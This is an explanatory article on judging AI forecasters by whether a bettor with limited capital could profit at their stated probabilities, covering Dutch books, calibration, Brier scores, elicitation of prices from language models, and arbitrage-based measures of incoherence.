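# Judging AI forecasters by whether bounded bettors can profit

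## What it means to bet against a forecaster

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an uncertain event, such as a 0.7 chance of rain tomorrow. People now ask language models for such forecasts on subjects from natural disasters to the economy. A single forecast is hard to fault. If a model gives rain a probability of 0.7 and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been good, because it also implied a 0.3 chance of a dry day. Judging a forecaster therefore requires a collection of forecasts and a rule for what would count against them.

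One such rule, taken from gambling, treats every stated probability as a price at which anyone may bet, on either side. The forecasts are at fault if somebody with limited money could get rich by betting at those prices. Mathematicians and philosophers worked out the main versions of this idea in the 1920s and 1930s, and researchers have since applied it to language models.

### A probability as a price

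Suppose a forecaster gives an event probability p. Then p can serve as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. A bettor who buys a ticket gains 1 − p if the event happens and loses p if it does not. The bettor can also sell the forecaster a ticket for p, paying 1 if the event happens. If y is the outcome (1 or 0) and s is the number of tickets bought, with fractions allowed and negative numbers for sales, the bettor's gain is s(y − p).

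If the event has probability p, this gain averages zero whether the bettor buys or sells. If the event has some other probability q, each ticket bought earns q − p on average. A bettor who can tell whether the price is too low or too high can therefore make money on average by buying in the first case and selling in the second.

The bettor and the money are both imaginary. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) treated the probabilities stated by fifteen models as prices, but nobody could trade at them. The "profits" only measured how inconsistent a model's answers were with one another. Researchers variously call the bettor Skeptic, a gambler, a trader or an arbitrageur.

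### A sure profit and a likely one

In the first example, a language model gives a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and, in a separate conversation, 0.6 to no rain. The bettor sells the model a ticket on each outcome for 0.60, collecting 1.20 in total. Each ticket pays 1.00 if its outcome happens. Exactly one will, so the bettor pays out 1.00 and keeps 0.20. A set of bets that guarantees the bettor a profit is called a Dutch book. If both answers had been 0.4, the bettor would have bought both tickets for 0.80 and collected 1.00.

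The bettor profits whatever the weather turns out to be, because the two answers contradict each other. Either answer might be good on its own, and the Dutch book doesn't show which one is bad.

In the second example, a model answers 0.5 to every question in a long series, and also answers 0.5 when asked about the opposite event. The events happen 70% of the time. The prices of an event and its opposite now add up to 1, as they should, and no combination of tickets guarantees a profit. But a ticket that costs 0.50 and pays 1 if the event happens earns 0.20 on average. This is the same profit as in the first example, but the bettor now has to take a risk to earn it.

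The effect of that risk depends on how much the bettor stakes. Suppose the bettor starts with a capital of 1 and spends a fifth of the current capital on tickets in each round. The capital is multiplied by 1.2 if the event happens and by 0.8 if it doesn't. Seven successes in ten rounds, in any order, turn 1 into about 1.83, and seventy in a hundred turn it into about 430. But ten failures in a row would leave the bettor with about 0.11, and the prices don't rule that out. Staking too much is also dangerous. A bettor who spends four fifths of the capital each time would have only 0.49 left after ten rounds with seven successes.

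If the model answers 0.7 instead, the cautious bettor who spends a fifth of the capital on tickets each time finishes the ten rounds with about 0.91. That price matches the frequency, so the bettor has no advantage to exploit.

### Coherence, calibration, accuracy and informativeness

The models in the first and second examples fail in different ways, so it helps to have a separate term for each failure.

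A set of probabilities is *coherent* if it fits a single probability distribution or, equivalently, if it admits no Dutch book. The answers 0.6 and 0.6 are incoherent, while 0.5 and 0.5 are coherent. Coherence depends only on how the probabilities fit together, so a coherent forecast can still be implausible. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150% is coherent.

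A forecaster is *calibrated* if its prices match how often events happen. For example, about 70% of the events it prices at 0.7 should happen. The model that always outputs 0.5 is coherent but miscalibrated.

*Accuracy* is how close forecasts are to the outcome of each event. For probabilities, it is usually measured by the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed it in 1950. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens, because every forecast is off by 0.5. One who always answers 0.7, for events that happen 70% of the time, scores 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

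*Informativeness* is how well forecasts separate the events that happen from those that do not. The constant forecast of 0.7 is calibrated but uninformative. *Calibeating* (2022), by Dean Foster and Sergiu Hart, gives the example of rain that falls every other day. One forecaster alternates correctly between 100% and 0%, and another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated in the long run, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

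An identity ties three of these qualities together. Sort the forecasts into groups that share the same stated probability. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives in a few lines of algebra that

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

The calibration error is the average squared gap between a group's stated probability and the frequency with which its events happened. Resolution measures informativeness as the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency. Uncertainty depends only on the events, and with an overall frequency of 0.7 it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. For a constant forecast of 0.5, the identity gives 0.04 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.25. The table applies the identity to five coherent forecasters, all facing events that happen 70% of the time.

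| Stated probabilities | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Always 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 for half of the events and 0.5 for the rest, with matching frequencies | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| 1 for events that happen, 0 for the others | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 0 for events that happen, 1 for the others | 1 | 0.21 | 1 |

The forecasts in the last row are both as inaccurate and as informative as forecasts can be, since anyone who reversed them would know every outcome.

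Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, warned that good agreement between forecasts and frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are. He gave an example of ten actual rain forecasts, where it rained on three of the ten occasions. A constant forecast of 0.3 would have matched that frequency and scored 0.42 (0.21 on the modern scale, which is half as long). The real forecasts scored better, at 0.19 (about 0.10), because the forecaster knew something about particular days. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) notes that calibration gets harder as predictions become more informative.

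A bettor can profit from incoherent forecasts by doing the arithmetic and from miscalibrated ones by noticing the pattern, but needs the missing information to profit from uninformative ones. Suppose a model always answers 0.7, and a bettor can tell the events with a 90% chance from those with a 50% chance. The bettor earns 0.20 per ticket on average by buying tickets on the likelier events and selling tickets on the others, exactly as much as a bettor can earn against the model that always answers 0.5. A bettor who knows only the overall frequency earns nothing from the constant 0.7, and so could not show that the model is uninformative.

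### Three versions of the standard

"No bettor should be able to get rich" can mean several things, depending on what the bettor has to achieve and with what means.

**No guaranteed profit.** The probabilist Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that the prices of a finite collection of events allow no Dutch book if and only if they are coherent. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had mentioned Dutch books earlier, in passing. Checking whether a set of prices is coherent is a routine optimisation problem, and the prices of 0.6 and 0.6 in the first example fail this check.

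Philosophers have long disputed whether a Dutch book shows that a person is irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists several objections: the person may refuse to bet, may never meet a clever bookmaker, and might even profit, since reversing every bet turns the sure loss into a sure gain. These are good objections to the claim that people *ought* to be coherent, but they have much less force when the Dutch book is used only to measure a model's incoherence. An evaluator who has the model's answers can always act as the bookmaker, choose the direction of every bet, and proceed without the model's consent.

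The more serious limitation is that coherent forecasts may be uninformative. Vovk (2023) remarks in *Logic of subjective probability* that coherence alone establishes no connection between forecasts and reality. The bettor has to wait for outcomes to test that connection.

**No large gain from limited capital.** The bettor starts with 1, bets on one event after another at the forecaster's prices, and may never place a bet that could push the capital below 0. The mathematician Jean Ville developed the essentials of this approach in 1939, and Shafer and Vovk (2001) built a theory of probability on them in *Probability and Finance*. They hypothesize that no betting strategy that is certain to avoid bankruptcy has a reasonable chance of making the bettor rich. In the finite version, "rich" means multiplying the initial capital by a large factor, while in the mathematically tidier version for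 endless sequences, it means becoming infinitely rich.

The bettor must be barred from debt because, with unlimited credit, they could double the stake after every loss, recover everything at the first win, and almost surely profit against even a flawless forecaster. In *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023), Glenn Shafer therefore forbids the bettor to borrow or raise more money during the betting.

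Because the bettor cannot go into debt, the capital measures the evidence so far against the forecaster. Ville proved that if the forecasts are right, the capital has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. Vovk suggests using the statistician Harold Jeffreys's scale, on which a capital below about 3.2 is "not worth more than a bare mention", one between 10 and about 32 is strong evidence, and one above 100 is decisive. After the ten rounds described above, the bettor has 1.83, which is barely any evidence against the model that always answers 0.5. After a hundred rounds, the evidence is decisive. The scale does not measure a forecaster's success, since a capital that stays near 1 may mean either that the forecasts are good or that the bettor bet badly.

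This standard also covers Dutch books, provided the contradictory tickets can be traded at the same time. Suppose that every day the forecaster prices a new pair of contradictory claims at 0.6 each. A bettor who sells both tickets gains at least 0.20 per pair without risk, and the total profit is limited only by the number of such pairs.

**No unlimited gain with limited computing power.** Both standards so far place no limit on how much the bettor can calculate, which is unreasonable for some questions. For example, the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 is either provably true or provably false, so a bettor who has computed the digit can make a sure profit at any price strictly between 0 and 1. Yet 0.1 seems sensible for a forecaster without the time to compute the digit, since answering 0 or 1 would claim certainty it doesn't have.

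In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) therefore weaken de Finetti's demand. They allow only bettors whose strategies can be computed in polynomial time, meaning that the computation on day n takes no more steps than some fixed power of n. A forecaster meets their criterion if no such bettor can make unlimited profits over time while risking only a finite amount. They prove that a computable forecaster of this kind exists, though they call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Because the criterion covers infinitely many days, no finite record of bets can settle whether a forecaster meets it. Practical tests can still use the idea that a fair test should match the bettor's resources to the task.

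### The appeal for AI

Most tests of forecasting compare forecasts with outcomes, so testing forecasts about the distant future means waiting for years, by which time the model will be long out of use. A search for Dutch books needs no outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar asked a model about one-day stock returns two, five and ten years ahead and immediately found contradictions among its answers. The search also works on questions that nobody will ever resolve. Because it detects only contradictions, however, it misses wrong forecasts that are consistent with one another.

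A betting test that is settled by outcomes uses only the forecaster's prices and what then happened. Many statistical tests also need a model of how the data arise, such as an assumption that the events are independent. Shafer and Vovk explain why this fits weather forecasting badly. The forecaster may be a huge computer program under constant revision, which draws on maps and measurements that appear nowhere in the record of forecasts, and no single probability distribution written down in advance describes what it will announce. This description fits a language model at least as well. Its developers may replace it halfway through the test, it may look things up on the web, and its questions may be of very different kinds, but the bettor's arithmetic stays the same.

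Betting against a forecaster doesn't require deciding what its probabilities mean. It is an open question whether a language model has beliefs and whether the probabilities it prints express them. Andrews and Sarkar don't try to settle this, and they measure coherence as a property of the responses. Shafer takes the same position on forecasters in general. Whether the probabilities are objective or personal, his test assesses only whether the forecasts are good "relative to the knowledge and skill of whoever is doing the testing".

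## Turning a language model's answers into betting prices

A language model produces text, so an evaluator has to decide how to get a price between 0 and 1 from it. This process is called elicitation. Two sensible procedures can get different prices from the same model for the same question, so a betting test measures the elicitation procedure as well as the model.

### Four ways to obtain a price

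The simplest method is to ask the model for a probability. This works with any model, including commercial ones that return only text, and it lets the model reason before answering. It also takes little compute. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) used stated probabilities because the alternatives were infeasible at the scale of its experiments. However, stated probabilities are coarse and often too high. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that most stated confidences are multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%.

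The second method uses the model's token probabilities. A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then picking one. For a yes-or-no question, the evaluator can look up the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly. If "yes" has probability 0.60, "no" has 0.20 and other tokens share the rest, the price of a bet on "yes" is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. This method gives fine-grained prices without repeated queries, but developers of commercial models often withhold the probabilities.

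Token probabilities also measure how likely the model is to write particular words, which depends on more than the event. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, describes a model that assigns 0.45 to "urgent review" and 0.15 to "immediate escalation". After a harmless rewording of the prompt, the probabilities become 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase changes, but the total for their shared meaning stays at 0.60. Dixon therefore fixes in advance which phrases count as the same answer and corrects the totals using cases with known probabilities. The corrected totals did better than the probabilities the same models wrote in their answers, but a bettor who trades at them is testing the correction as well as the model.

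The third method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. If the model answers immediately and the evaluator samples from its unmodified token probabilities, the frequency of "yes" only approximates the token probability. If the model reasons first, the frequency averages over many lines of reasoning. Even with a hundred queries, a price near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.05.

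A more basic problem is that a model may assign rain a probability of 0.7 and still reasonably answer "yes" every time, because "yes" is the better guess. The frequency of "yes" answers would then give a price of 1 instead of 0.7. Instructing the model to randomise its answers doesn't reliably help. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) found that models could recognise which biased coin had produced a set of tosses but could not faithfully imitate the coin. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces this weakness to instruction training.

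The fourth method asks the model to answer a question and state its confidence in the answer. That confidence is the price of a ticket on "this answer is correct". *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes the bet explicit. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points, and declining to answer earns 0. With confidence c, answering earns c − λ(1 − c) points on average, which is positive when c exceeds λ/(1 + λ). If λ is 4, answering is worthwhile only when confidence is above 0.8.

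This method suits any question with a checkable answer, but the model's own answer determines which event is being priced. If it answers "Paris" in one run and "Lyon" in another, the two confidences are prices of different tickets. Confidence scores can also be useful without being good prices. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose mathematical conjectures and stated its chance of resolving each one. The stated chances were informative, because they helped to rank the problems, but they were badly miscalibrated.

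### An audit of a model that outputs probabilities

Some recent systems, called typed-decision models, return a probability instead of text. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested whether the probabilities from one of them, TypeSafe's Jev, are consistent with one another. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. For example, a premise may establish a hypothesis, contradict it or leave it open. For each label, they asked Jev whether it applied, whether it did not, and whether one of the other two did. They also asked once per item which label applied.

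Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, answered the same questions. Its prices were obtained in two ways, from the first token of the answer and from stated numbers. The table covers the 480 pairs of a statement and its negation, whose prices should add up to 1.

| Source of the prices | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Average sum minus 1 | "No" to both | "Yes" to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
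| Jev | 0.064 | +0.054 | 1 | 31 |
| Qwen, first token | 0.293 | −0.264 | 196 | 4 |
| Qwen, stated number | 0.122 | +0.054 | 10 | 47 |

The distance between the sum of the two prices and 1 is a bettor's sure profit from trading one ticket on each statement. The bettor would usually buy both tickets at Qwen's first-token prices, but would more often sell both at its stated prices. The model and the questions were the same, so a good part of the incoherence must come from how the prices were elicited. The stated prices were also coarse, as 70% of them were either 0.95 or 0.05.

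Jev's prices were the most coherent of the three sets, but a bettor could still exploit them. Its three separate prices for the labels of an item added up to 1.14 on average, so a bettor who sold all three tickets would keep about 0.14. Random variation explains little of this incoherence, because identical requests to Jev gave answers that differed by 0.012 on average, which would produce a distance of only about 0.013 in the table's first column.

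On pairs where Jev and Qwen's first-token readout gave the original statement similar probabilities, the distance was 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for Qwen. Jev's advantage therefore did not come only from giving more extreme prices, which leave less room for error. The comparison involves only one language model, with its reasoning switched off. Li and colleagues also used a single wording for each type of question, so they could not separate trouble with negation from general sensitivity to wording.

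### Freezing the forecaster

A price depends on how the evaluator obtains it, so the forecaster under test is the whole system: the model version, the prompt, the sampling settings, and the rules for reading and rounding the answer. The evaluator should fix all of these before the betting starts. Otherwise, anyone can profit from noise alone by trying twenty wordings and reporting the most contradictory pair.

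That noise can be large. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) ran a forecasting system built on a small Qwen model twice with different random seeds. The two runs' forecasts differed by 0.06 on average, even though each forecast was already the median of five samples. Much of the variation can come from the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models generate several lines of reasoning about the same case and then sampled several probabilities after each. The line of reasoning accounted for about half of the variance in the probabilities.

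Rounding matters less. Rounding a price to two decimals moves it by at most 0.005, so it can create at most 0.005 of guaranteed profit per ticket traded. Rounding to the nearest 5% can create up to 0.025.

Some products send different questions to different models, which makes the router part of the forecaster too. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) collected prices from three models on which party would win New York's 2026 election for governor, and the prices of 0.83, 0.26 and 0.24 added up to about 1.33. Each model priced only one outcome, so none contradicted itself, but a bettor could exploit any service that published all three prices.

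*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) gives a practical example of freezing. For every question, the evaluators recorded one probability at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most likely next token. They also fixed the reasoning effort and length limits, and released the model identifiers, prompt templates, software versions and the program that extracts the probability. If a developer replaces the model during a test against outcomes, the result applies to the sequence of models. Contradictory prices from before and after the replacement don't show that either version contradicts itself.

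### The law of one price

In Li and colleagues' audit, Jev's price for a label differed by 0.09 on average between a yes/no question and a choice among three labels. This violates the law of one price, the economic principle that the same good should cost the same everywhere. Here the good is a ticket on an event. If one wording yields a price of 0.70 and another yields 0.55, a bettor can buy at 0.55, sell at 0.70 and keep 0.15 whether or not the event happens, because the payouts cancel.

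The law applies only when both wordings describe the same event, so someone must decide before the test whether they do. The evaluator must also separate the effect of wording from random variation. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) did this for advice on high-stakes decisions, where the same facts can be described as gains or as losses. It collected three answers to each version and compared the disagreement within versions to the disagreement between them. Across seven models, the disagreement between versions was substantially larger.

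Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, argues that training a model to imitate text can itself break the law of one price. Suppose that two authors write equal shares of the training text. The first always asserts some claim and the second always denies it. The first author writes 70% of the time in a formal style and 30% in a casual one, while the second does the reverse. By Bayes' rule, a formal passage comes from the first author with probability

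(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7.

A perfect imitator therefore affirms the claim with probability 0.7 in a formal context and 0.3 in a casual one. A bettor who sells one ticket on the claim at 0.7 in the formal context and buys one at 0.3 in the casual context gains 0.4, whether or not the claim is true. In general, if the imitator affirms the claim with probabilities (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2 in the two contexts, the prices differ by ρ.

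Within each style the imitator is coherent, since its probabilities of affirming and denying the claim add up to one. More text or a larger model would not remove the difference in prices between styles, because the usual training objective rewards accurate prediction of each passage in its own context and includes no comparison of a claim's prices across contexts.

The imitator is right to use style when predicting this text, because style is real evidence about who is writing. Dragonevskiy accepts this but argues that the situation changes when people use the model. They can ask in any style or language they like, and their choice is not evidence about whether the claim is true. The training objective rewards simulating authors, but users need answers that don't depend on how they ask.

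The reply succeeds, but it also limits the argument. If 0.7 and 0.3 are forecasts of what the next passage will assert, they refer to two different events, and nobody can guarantee a profit by trading one against the other. A Dutch book is possible only if someone treats both numbers as prices of the claim itself. The theorem also concerns a pure imitator, whereas developers train chat models further after the imitation stage. Researchers would have to measure whether the gap remains after that training.

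### Measuring prices across formats

Dragonevskiy's experiment E-A0 looked for such gaps in four small models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, three from the Qwen2.5 family and SmolLM3-3B. It used 600 small sets of related statements, such as a claim and its negation, about fictional and real subjects. Each question came in three formats: Russian yes/no, English true/false and a numbered choice in Russian. The prices came from the probabilities of the first answer token. Half of the queries included an irrelevant preamble, following Andrews and Sarkar.

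Before running the experiment, Dragonevskiy committed to abandoning the project if the median guaranteed profit was below 0.05 for every model. Every model's median was below that threshold, as the second column of the table shows. Dragonevskiy accepted the negative result for the planned measure and presented the cross-format results as an analysis after the fact. The cross-format results led to a newly planned series of training experiments.

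| Model | Median profit, planned measure | Mean profit between two formats | Statements with a cross-format profit above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.024 | 0.151 | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.000 | 0.021 | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0001 | 0.064 | 13.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.019 | 0.070 | 7.5% |

Profits are per unit of stake, which the paper defines as tickets bought plus tickets sold. For each unit, the bettor buys half a ticket and sells half a ticket, so a profit of 0.15 corresponds to a gap of about 0.30 between the two prices. The largest model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities but incoherent when comparing mountains and rivers, where the median profits were 0.43 for mountains and 0.48 for rivers.

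The contrast between the columns is weaker than it looks, because one column gives a median over several kinds of question, which can mask severe failures in one kind. On negations alone, the smallest model's median profit within a single format was 0.47 in Russian and 0.17 in English. In a later check, almost all of the 7B model's prices were near 0 or 1, which accounts for part of its coherence. The two formats also differ in both language and answer words, so the experiment can't show which of these moved the prices.

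Three errors in reading the answers nearly spoiled the results. First, a Cyrillic letter used as an answer option matched the first token of the Russian word for "true". This inverted answers in the first run, so Dragonevskiy discarded it. Second, a template for models that reason before answering took up the first answer token. Third, answers in the numbered format had correlations of only about 0.02 to 0.4 with answers in the other two formats, and they flipped when an irrelevant preamble came first, so Dragonevskiy excluded the numbered format from the cross-format figures.

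The experiment had a safeguard that rejected questions where too little probability fell on the permitted answers, but it caught none of these errors on its own. They showed up as wild disagreements between prices in different formats. Comparing formats is therefore a good way to find faults in the measurement, but a large profit may come from a bug in the evaluator's code, so evaluators should check for one before blaming the model.

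### Separate buying and selling prices

A forecaster with little information may prefer to give a range. A natural reading is that the bettor must buy at the top of the range and sell at the bottom, as at a currency exchange. If a model gives rain a range of 0.5 to 0.7 and no rain a range of 0.4 to 0.6, buying both tickets costs 1.3 and selling both brings in 0.9, so neither is a Dutch book. If the ranges are instead 0.6 to 0.7 for rain and 0.5 to 0.6 for no rain, selling both brings in 1.1 and guarantees the bettor a profit of 0.1.

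Dragonevskiy restates a general rule that goes back to the statistician Peter Walley. A bettor has no sure profit if and only if at least one coherent set of prices fits inside all the ranges. In the first case, prices of 0.55 and 0.45 fit. The rule also relaxes the law of one price, because two wordings of a question can produce different ranges without giving the bettor a sure profit, as long as the ranges overlap.

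A model can abuse this tolerance by always answering "between 0 and 1", which amounts to offering to sell tickets for 1 and buy them for 0. No bettor can profit at those prices, even one who knows the outcome, yet the answer provides no information. Replacing the range with its midpoint doesn't solve the problem, because it turns complete uncertainty into a firm price of 0.5. An evaluator who accepts ranges therefore has to penalise their width separately.

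A penalty on wide ranges would, by itself, teach the model to give narrow ranges without good reason. Bets on questions with known outcomes can counter this. If a model narrows its range to between 0.80 and 0.85 for events that happen 60% of the time, a bettor who sells at 0.80 gains 0.20 per ticket on average. Dragonevskiy conjectures that the penalty and the bets together would lead the model to give ranges whose width matches its real uncertainty. The paper does not prove this, and its experiments used only single prices, not ranges.

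### Whether models bet at their own prices

A betting test doesn't require the model's consent, but it is little help in predicting how the model will act if its actions don't depend on the probabilities it gives.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, asked seven models for probabilities on open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, then showed them the market's probabilities and asked them to bet. No model bet on the side favoured by its own probability more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet against their own probabilities in a majority of cases. Most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin, so they did not simply misunderstand betting.

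Wang and colleagues found a similar failure in ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The models kept answering almost every question even when the penalty for a wrong answer was 100 times the reward for a right one. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-mini's decisions under high penalties agreed with its stated confidence only 26% of the time. Mechanically applying the λ/(1 + λ) rule to the stated confidences improved all ten models' scores after penalties, so the confidences contained useful information that the models' own decisions did not reflect.

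Studies that include stronger models have found more favourable results. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability of a medical condition and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis. If the probability captures everything the model has extracted from the case, adding the diagnosis should not help to predict whether the patient has the condition. It did help, but fairly little for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, reducing prediction error by roughly 5% to 6% on average, compared with 15% for the smaller Llama 4 Scout.

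Smolin and Wilder tested bets more directly. They presented the same decision as an instruction to act above a certain probability, as a set of penalties for the two kinds of error, and as a bet. For example, a bet that wins 2 points or loses 1 is worth taking when the probability of winning is above one third. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they examined in detail, began acting close to the correct probability in all three versions. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the choice was called a bet. For the best models, a single stated probability also predicted the model's other answers and decisions about the same case almost as well as all of the remaining answers combined.

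More reasoning also seems to help, but it doesn't remove the problem. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* tested whether models chose whichever of two gambles they valued more highly. Their choices and valuations disagreed in 48.4% of cases at the lowest reasoning settings and in 30.7% at the highest.

Another way to obtain prices is to offer a model tickets at a series of prices and note where it stops buying. This method assumes that the model acts on the payoffs in the prompt, but *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models tend to fall back on their own preferences. With the weaker models in Smolin and Wilder's study, the prices would often be too low, because those models turn down bets that their own probabilities favour.

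## Finding a guaranteed profit before any outcome is known

An evaluator who has frozen the forecaster and recorded its prices can look for a Dutch book straight away. With two prices, as in the rain example, one addition is enough. With fourteen prices on overlapping events, the best Dutch book may combine purchases and sales that an evaluator would be unlikely to try. Evaluators therefore use linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints.

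### The linear program

The evaluator starts with n events whose logical relationships are clear, and the forecaster's prices for them, p₁ to pₙ. The evaluator then lists the possible worlds, meaning every combination of outcomes that could occur together. For example, the events "rain" and "no rain" have two possible worlds, not four, because exactly one of the two events happens. Finally, the evaluator fills in a table M, where Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in world j and 0 if it doesn't.

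For each event, the bettor chooses a stake bᵢ, which is the number of tickets to buy, or to sell if the number is negative. In world j, the bettor gains the sum of bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) over all the events. The guaranteed profit is the gain in the worst world, and the arbitrage profit is the highest guaranteed profit the bettor can achieve with a total stake of 1:

arbitrage profit = max over b of min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), where Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1.

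Without a limit on the total stake, the bettor could double the profit by doubling every bet, so even the slightest incoherence would allow unlimited profit. If the prices for rain and no rain are both 0.6, the bettor sells half a ticket on each outcome and keeps 0.10 whether or not it rains.

To make the problem linear, the evaluator adds an unknown, t, requires the gain in every world to be at least t, and maximises t. Standard software solves this in time polynomial in the number of events and worlds, though each new event can double the number of worlds. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposed this method for evaluating language models and emphasised that if the arbitrage profit is zero, no other test of the same answers can reveal an incoherence.

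Andrews and Sarkar give an example from their stock market study. A model priced a ticket on a stock's next daily return falling between −1 and 0 standard deviations at 0.4000, and a ticket on it falling between 0 and 1 at 0.3833. These prices add up to 0.7833, but the model priced the combined range, from −1 to 1, at 0.8167. The program's solution is to buy a third of a ticket on each part and sell a third of a ticket on the whole. The bettor receives 0.2722 and pays 0.2611, which leaves 0.0111. If the return lands in the combined range, the bettor collects a third from one of the bought tickets and pays out a third on the sold one. Otherwise no ticket pays, so the bettor keeps 0.0111 in either case.

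Adding events to the list cannot lower the arbitrage profit, because the bettor can ignore the new tickets. Comparing two models is therefore fair only if both priced the same events.

### Why the profit is also a distance

The arbitrage profit is also the smallest number d such that changing each price by at most d can make the prices coherent.

One half of the proof bounds the guaranteed profit by an average profit. Any coherent forecast q comes from some probability distribution π over the worlds, so qᵢ = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼπⱼ. If the worlds occurred with these probabilities, the bettor's average profit would be Σᵢ bᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ). A guaranteed profit can't exceed the average profit, and with a total stake of 1 the average can't exceed the largest gap |qᵢ − pᵢ|. So for every coherent forecast q, no bettor can guarantee a profit larger than the distance from the prices to q.

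The other half shows that the bettor can guarantee as much as the distance to the nearest coherent forecast. The gain in the worst world is also the lowest average gain over all distributions π, because an average is lowest when all the weight falls on the worst world. Therefore

arbitrage profit = max over b of min over π of Σᵢ bᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ).

The expression is linear in b and linear in π, and both range over closed, bounded and convex sets. Under these conditions, the minimax theorem allows the maximum and the minimum to trade places. The bettor now responds to a known q, and the best response is to put the entire stake on the event with the largest gap, buying if its price is below qᵢ and selling if it is above. This gives

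arbitrage profit = min over π of maxᵢ |qᵢ − pᵢ|.

In the stock example, raising the prices of the two parts by 0.0111 and lowering the price of the whole by 0.0111 gives about 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056. This forecast is coherent because the parts now add up to the whole, apart from rounding. Its distance from the original forecast, 0.0111, equals the profit the bets guarantee, so no bets can guarantee more and no coherent forecast is closer.

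The equality predates language models. Dragonevskiy, who gives a similar proof, credits Schervish and colleagues (2002) with measuring incoherence by a guaranteed loss, and De Bona and Finger (2015) with showing that betting measures and distance measures coincide. Because of the equality, an arbitrage profit of 0.02 means that every coherent set of prices differs from the forecaster's by 0.02 or more on at least one price.

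### Fourteen questions about tomorrow's return

Andrews and Sarkar drew 100 stock-days, two stocks on each of 50 trading dates between August and December 2025. Each prompt gave the stock's previous 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, and normally withheld the company's name. Boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 divided the next day's return into four ranges. These ranges form 14 events (four single ranges, six pairs and four triples), excluding the impossible event and the certain one. The model priced each event in a separate session, as if different users had asked. Across 15 models and all variations of the experiment, the study collected 365,100 prices.

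The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with a mean arbitrage profit of 0.0021. The least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, averaged 0.1994, almost a hundred times as much. Rounding explains little of even the smaller figure, because the models gave four decimal places, which can create a profit of at most 0.00005. GPT-OSS-120B's profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. For returns two, five and ten years ahead, its mean profit was between 0.0070 and 0.0080, more than three times the next-day figure.

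The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.1966 and 0.2157. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in arbitrage profit, which reflects how coherent their answers were, but only 32 differed clearly in Brier scores calculated from the same answers. This is partly because luck in the stock market affects only the Brier scores.

The two rankings nevertheless largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean an identical order. The evidence for using coherence as a quick substitute for accuracy is still thin. It comes from fifteen models and one kind of question, and stronger models may simply be better at both tasks. Several of the models also had training data from after the forecast dates, so they might have seen some of the returns, which would have artificially improved their Brier scores. Andrews and Sarkar add that they have not shown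 that the models would rank in the same order if the questions were asked in other ways.

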